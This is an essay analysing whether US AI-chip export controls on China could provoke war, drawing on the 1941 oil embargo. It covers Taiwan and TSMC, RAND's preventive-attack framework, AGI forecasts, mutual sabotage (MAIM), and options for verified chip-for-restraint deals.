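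In 1941 Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina as a condition for getting oil. It has attached no comparable demand to AI chips, so China's leaders do not have to choose between chips and territory. But they also cannot get the chips back by changing their behavior, and Latham is right that the policy has "no clear offramp". The lack of an offramp is most dangerous when the target finds its situation unbearable, and China has not behaved as though it does. Japan was still asking for 4 million tons of American oil a year in the last weeks before the war, whereas Beijing told companies to avoid the H20 and held back deliveries of the H200 after Washington had agreed to sell both.

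The biggest difference from 1941 is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

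Advanced AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defense reliable. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. Leaders who doubt this might want to act while their nuclear weapons still protect them.

### Two motives for attacking Taiwan

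China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips. China could attack to seize TSMC's factories or to stop the United States from getting the chips.

Seizing the factories would gain China little, because they depend on foreign machines, software and chemicals. Pham and Scholten add that ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Pham and Scholten concede that if TSMC could run on Taiwanese supplies alone, China would have a strong incentive to invade, because it could capture the plants and immediately lead the industry. Japan had a similar incentive to take the Dutch oil fields.

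Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, are more worried about the other motive, cutting off the American supply of chips. They argue that the American lead in AI rests largely on Taiwanese chips, which American controls increasingly keep from China. Stopping production would therefore hurt the United States more than China and might let China catch up, even if the factories never worked again. They also think China's opportunity will not last, though they doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. TSMC opened an advanced plant in Arizona in late 2024, but its chips still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging.

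Even a successful attack would not let China catch up quickly. Pham and Scholten give the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 percent, though the Federal Reserve considers such figures uncertain. If the total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the gap is about 12 million. Huawei would need more than 13 years to make that many at its 2026 rate, even if American computing power stopped growing. Huawei could expand production, but it would have to do so during a war and without foreign memory or machine parts. An attack would mainly stop the American lead from growing, which might be enough for Chinese leaders who thought the next few years of American growth would be decisive.

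Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter most in Beijing's choice. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and it would want Taiwan even if the island made no chips. Xi has ordered the military to be ready to invade by 2027, but that doesn't mean he has decided to attack. He has reasons to hold off, including a fragile economy and doubts about a military with little combat experience and recent corruption scandals.

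China would lose supplies in such a war too. Its companies rent foreign data centers full of chips that TSMC made, and its own chip factories still buy foreign machines, parts and chemicals. Denial affects the danger most directly by reducing these potential losses. Each new restriction leaves China with less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop, though denial did not make the United States depend on Taiwan. The November 2026 rule on remote access, for example, will take away some of the rented computing power that China would otherwise risk losing in a war.

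Once the United States can make enough chips at home, China can no longer slow it down much by attacking Taiwan, but until then, new American factories give Beijing a reason to act sooner. Pham and Scholten add that the United States might be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could supply itself. They therefore favor spreading production among allies over moving the whole supply chain to the United States, though they consider the Arizona plant a reasonable hedge.

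China could also blockade Taiwan without invading. Pham and Scholten believe that dependence on foreign suppliers would discourage a blockade too, but less than it discourages an invasion. A blockade would work better for depriving the United States of chips than for capturing a working factory. China could also lift it if the United States offered a deal.

### RAND's framework for preventive attack

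In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organization RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask more generally when a state might use force over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes four variables from the published version: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The fourth includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting.

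Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would lose 100 if the United States gained a decisive advantage from AGI and used it against China. An attack would have an even chance of preventing this, and China would lose 30 from the war itself. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 100 × p − 30, where p is the chance that the United States would gain and use this advantage if China did nothing. China gains from attacking only if p is above 60 percent. If China would lose 60 from the war, it does better by waiting even if p is 100 percent. The expected shift in power and the fear of American demands both raise p.

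Burdette and Demelash find that the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if change will be rapid and the first country to succeed will keep its lead. Denying China chips mainly affects how long that lead would last. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect spying to make any American lead short-lived. But a country that steals a trained model still needs chips to run it on a large scale, so a shortage of chips makes spying a less reliable way to catch up.

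AGI might not shift power so suddenly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to useful tasks at a reasonable cost. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. If they are right, a few years' delay in getting chips would put China at a disadvantage but would rarely justify a war.

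Denying China chips does little to change how well an attack would work. American data centers, power plants and research staff are spread over a large country, and China would have to disable many of them. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening data centers further, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Taiwan is the exception, because so much of the chip supply passes through a few factories there.

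The main deterrent to an attack is the risk of nuclear war, which chip controls do not affect. Denial does weaken a smaller deterrent, the loss of trade, as it would in a war over Taiwan. This could matter if Chinese leaders thought a limited attack would not become nuclear, but losing some chip imports would hardly affect their decision if they thought it might.

Denial probably has its largest effect on whether Chinese leaders see conflict as inevitable. When Washington says it wants as large a lead as possible and names nothing China could do to regain access, they can reasonably wonder how the United States would behave with a much larger lead. The truce gives them a reason to think conflict is avoidable, since it shows that the United States will still trade some controls for things it needs. But Washington made those concessions because China could cut off its supply of rare earths,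 and Beijing cannot tell from them what to expect once the United States has other suppliers.

Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. One possible reason for the difference is that a country with AGI already knows how powerful it is, while one that fears a rival's future AGI has to act on a forecast.

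If they are right, the United States might be the attacker. Stokes raises strikes on Chinese data centers as an option Washington should consider if China comes close to AGI first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, presents this as a proposal to attack. Stokes's formal recommendation is more cautious: that the government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

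Denying China chips could make an American attack less likely. If China stayed well behind, American leaders would not have to choose between a strike and a Chinese AGI. People who use the 1941 analogy tend to miss this because they consider only how the target of denial might start a war. The same policy can make China more fearful and the United States less so, and its overall effect depends on which country is closer to using force.

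### How forecasts could change the timing

Expected arrival dates for AGI have moved much closer. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Others expect a much longer wait, including the researcher Ege Erdil, who in a debate later that month gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

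A leader in Beijing who accepted Erdil's longer forecast would see little to gain from attacking Taiwan over AI. American factories would probably replace much of Taiwan's chip output before AGI arrived, and China would have more than a decade to build its own supply of chips. A leader who believed the shorter forecasts would feel much more urgency. But an attack in 2027 would come too late to prevent AGI due that year, because American companies would already own the chips they needed to build it.

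The motive for attack is therefore strongest if leaders expect AGI in a few years, perhaps between 2028 and 2031. AGI would then be close enough to frighten them, and chips that TSMC has yet to make could still affect who builds it first. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect the United States to remain dependent on Taiwan during roughly the same years. If the predicted dates for AGI keep moving earlier, the pressure to attack might rise, then fall as leaders conclude that it is too late for an attack on Taiwan to affect the outcome. They might then become more interested in sabotaging data centers.

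There is little sign that China's leaders think this way yet. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mazarr says that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and consider widespread use of AI as important as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington AI policy institute IAPS, says that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that larger language models will lead to superintelligence.

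This skepticism makes an attack less likely for now, but it may not last. IAPS expects China's intelligence services to follow American AI research closely. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that rapid progress in American laboratories, continued export controls and alarming talk in Washington could together make China's leaders reconsider. Denial can therefore make an attack more likely by spreading the belief that AI will be decisive, since a government that restricts chips at great cost to its own companies appears to hold that belief.

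It is also unclear how leaders would respond to a frightening but uncertain forecast. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size and timing. Japan's leaders in 1941 had an estimate of their fuel in tons, whereas Chinese leaders would have to rely on disputed forecasts and tests of AI models, which would be a poor basis for starting a war.

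### Sabotage instead of war

A government that feared a rival's AI program could try to disrupt it without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states will respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a model's training to physically damaging data centers. In theory, the threat deters both sides from seeking a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

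Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to limit the spread of advanced chips, chiefly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. But they predict that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If they are right, chip controls meant to give the United States the largest possible lead make sabotage more likely.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that MAIM would keep the peace. They find the threat of physical attack hard to believe, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to act. Spies might not learn how far a rival's program had advanced, and a country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably prevent it. Each side would therefore watch the other with growing suspicion and might strike over a misunderstanding. Mazarr argues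 that Cold War deterrence worked differently because each side knew it could retaliate after being hit and had no need to strike first.

These criticisms apply more to a large campaign of destruction than to occasional covert interference. A state could spoil some of a rival's work without hitting hundreds of targets, and might hope to avoid blame. But such interference would probably cause only a short delay, and could start a crisis if the victim discovered it. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could also lead a country to enter a confrontation unaware that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

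*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why the United States and China might sabotage each other even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. In this game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a first strike to the model makes the outcome worse. But cooperation can become worthwhile, at least to stop the technology from spreading, when the model includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

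Several RAND researchers recommend making AI programs harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter new weapons, without trying to win a race or hold anyone back. Mazarr also recommends that the United States and China each formally promise not to attack the other's AI development. These measures would reduce the rewards of sabotage whether or not the chip controls continued. They would not remove China's complaint about the controls, and better-protected American data centers might increase China's fear of an American monopoly.

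### Leverage for a slowdown, or an obstacle to one

Denial might also reduce danger by making it easier for both countries to slow down. With a comfortable lead, the United States could pause to make its systems safer without worrying that China would overtake it. It could also offer chips in return for Chinese restraint. China, with fewer chips, would have less to gain by refusing.

The usual reply is that an agreement depends on trust, which denying China chips destroys. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They argue that if superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, racing to build it also brings grave risks of war and of losing control of the AI. Winning is therefore worth less than it seems, and the main problem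 is to persuade each side that the other will hold back.

The two arguments can be compared with a small example. The table shows invented payoffs to China, with higher numbers better.

| China's choice | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 0 |
| Race, without denial | 5 | 2 |
| Race, under denial | 4 | 1 |

Without denial, China does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the United States will too. The leverage argument is that denial makes racing less rewarding, which lowers this threshold to 20 percent. But if the controls also reduce China's estimate of that chance from 50 percent to 10 percent, China will race when it would otherwise have held back.

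Denial affects American incentives as well. A lead over China makes a pause safer for the United States, but it also makes racing more attractive. Officials in Washington have less reason to agree to a slowdown if they expect a shortage of chips to make China lose the race.

The record so far gives some support to both arguments. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS, so the chip controls had not made such talks impossible. But the leaders met during the truce, after Washington had begun to license the H200, and Pham and Scholten call the meeting inconclusive. The 2025 trade deals show that each country will make concessions to regain supplies. But in those deals the two sides mostly traded one restriction for another, and neither agreed to limit its own AI development.

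CNAS recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI while opening channels to discuss AGI, and it accepts that these two aims will always conflict to some degree. This approach can work for exchanging warnings or agreeing to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, because neither requires much trust. A joint slowdown would require far more trust from China, which would have to limit its own research while a rival with several times as much computing power promised not to use its advantage.

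### Making denial less provocative

The United States could restrict less by selling China somewhat older chips and withholding only the newest, as it has done with the H20 and H200. China would then have a supply to lose if it attacked Taiwan, and Chinese chipmakers would have fewer customers. But China could use the chips to train better models or improve its armed forces. The rules would also need to stay consistent, since buyers who expect them to change again will use each sale to stockpile.

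Washington could also allow China to buy chips while restricting the machines it needs to make its own. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considers tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and design tools as a way to keep China dependent on imports, so that it has more to lose by starting a war. He warns that this could be expensive for the United States. It would also give Beijing a strong reason to suspect that the imports would stop in a crisis, since that possibility is the point of the policy. This dependence deters an attack only while China expects to keep getting chips if it stays at peace.

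That expectation would be easier to sustain if the controls specified how they could end. Pham and Scholten favor sunset clauses, which end a restriction on a set date unless the government renews it, and clear conditions for removing restrictions earlier. End dates are easy to write but can create their own uncertainty, as the two-month extensions of the current truce have done. Conditions are harder to define. If Washington objects to what China's army does with AI, it could name practices that must stop, but it would have trouble checking whether they had. If it objects to China having leading AI at all, China could meet the condition only by staying behind in AI.

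Plans for easing the controls would also have to suit different forecasts of AI progress. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organization, recommends controls flexible enough to change as AI develops. It argues that the controls could become counterproductive and increase the danger to Taiwan if progress is slow enough to give China time to become self-sufficient. But officials could also tighten flexible rules easily, which gives China less reason to rely on them.

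A more ambitious arrangement would give China chips in return for restraint that the United States could verify. China might, for example, report its largest training runs and let inspectors visit the data centers where they take place. The United States would have to accept similar limits, since inspecting only China would look like a way to preserve the American lead. Washington could supply the chips in small batches, because it could not take back any it had delivered. If it divided 100,000 chips into ten deliveries, for instance, it would lose only the latest 10,000 to a broken promise before it stopped the rest.

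Verification is the hardest part. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can measure progress in software, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, unscientific and frequently wrong. Chips that report their location would help, and the Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would require something similar. But Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could be tracked or shut off remotely, and Beijing could conclude that a device for locating chips also lets Washington disable them.

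Partial limits could begin soon, because they need only American licenses and a government willing to leave them unchanged. They would give China something to lose but wouldn't specify how it could end the remaining restrictions. An exchange of chips for verified restraint would make that clearer than the other designs would, but it needs inspections that neither country has agreed to and a limit on American AI that no administration has offered.
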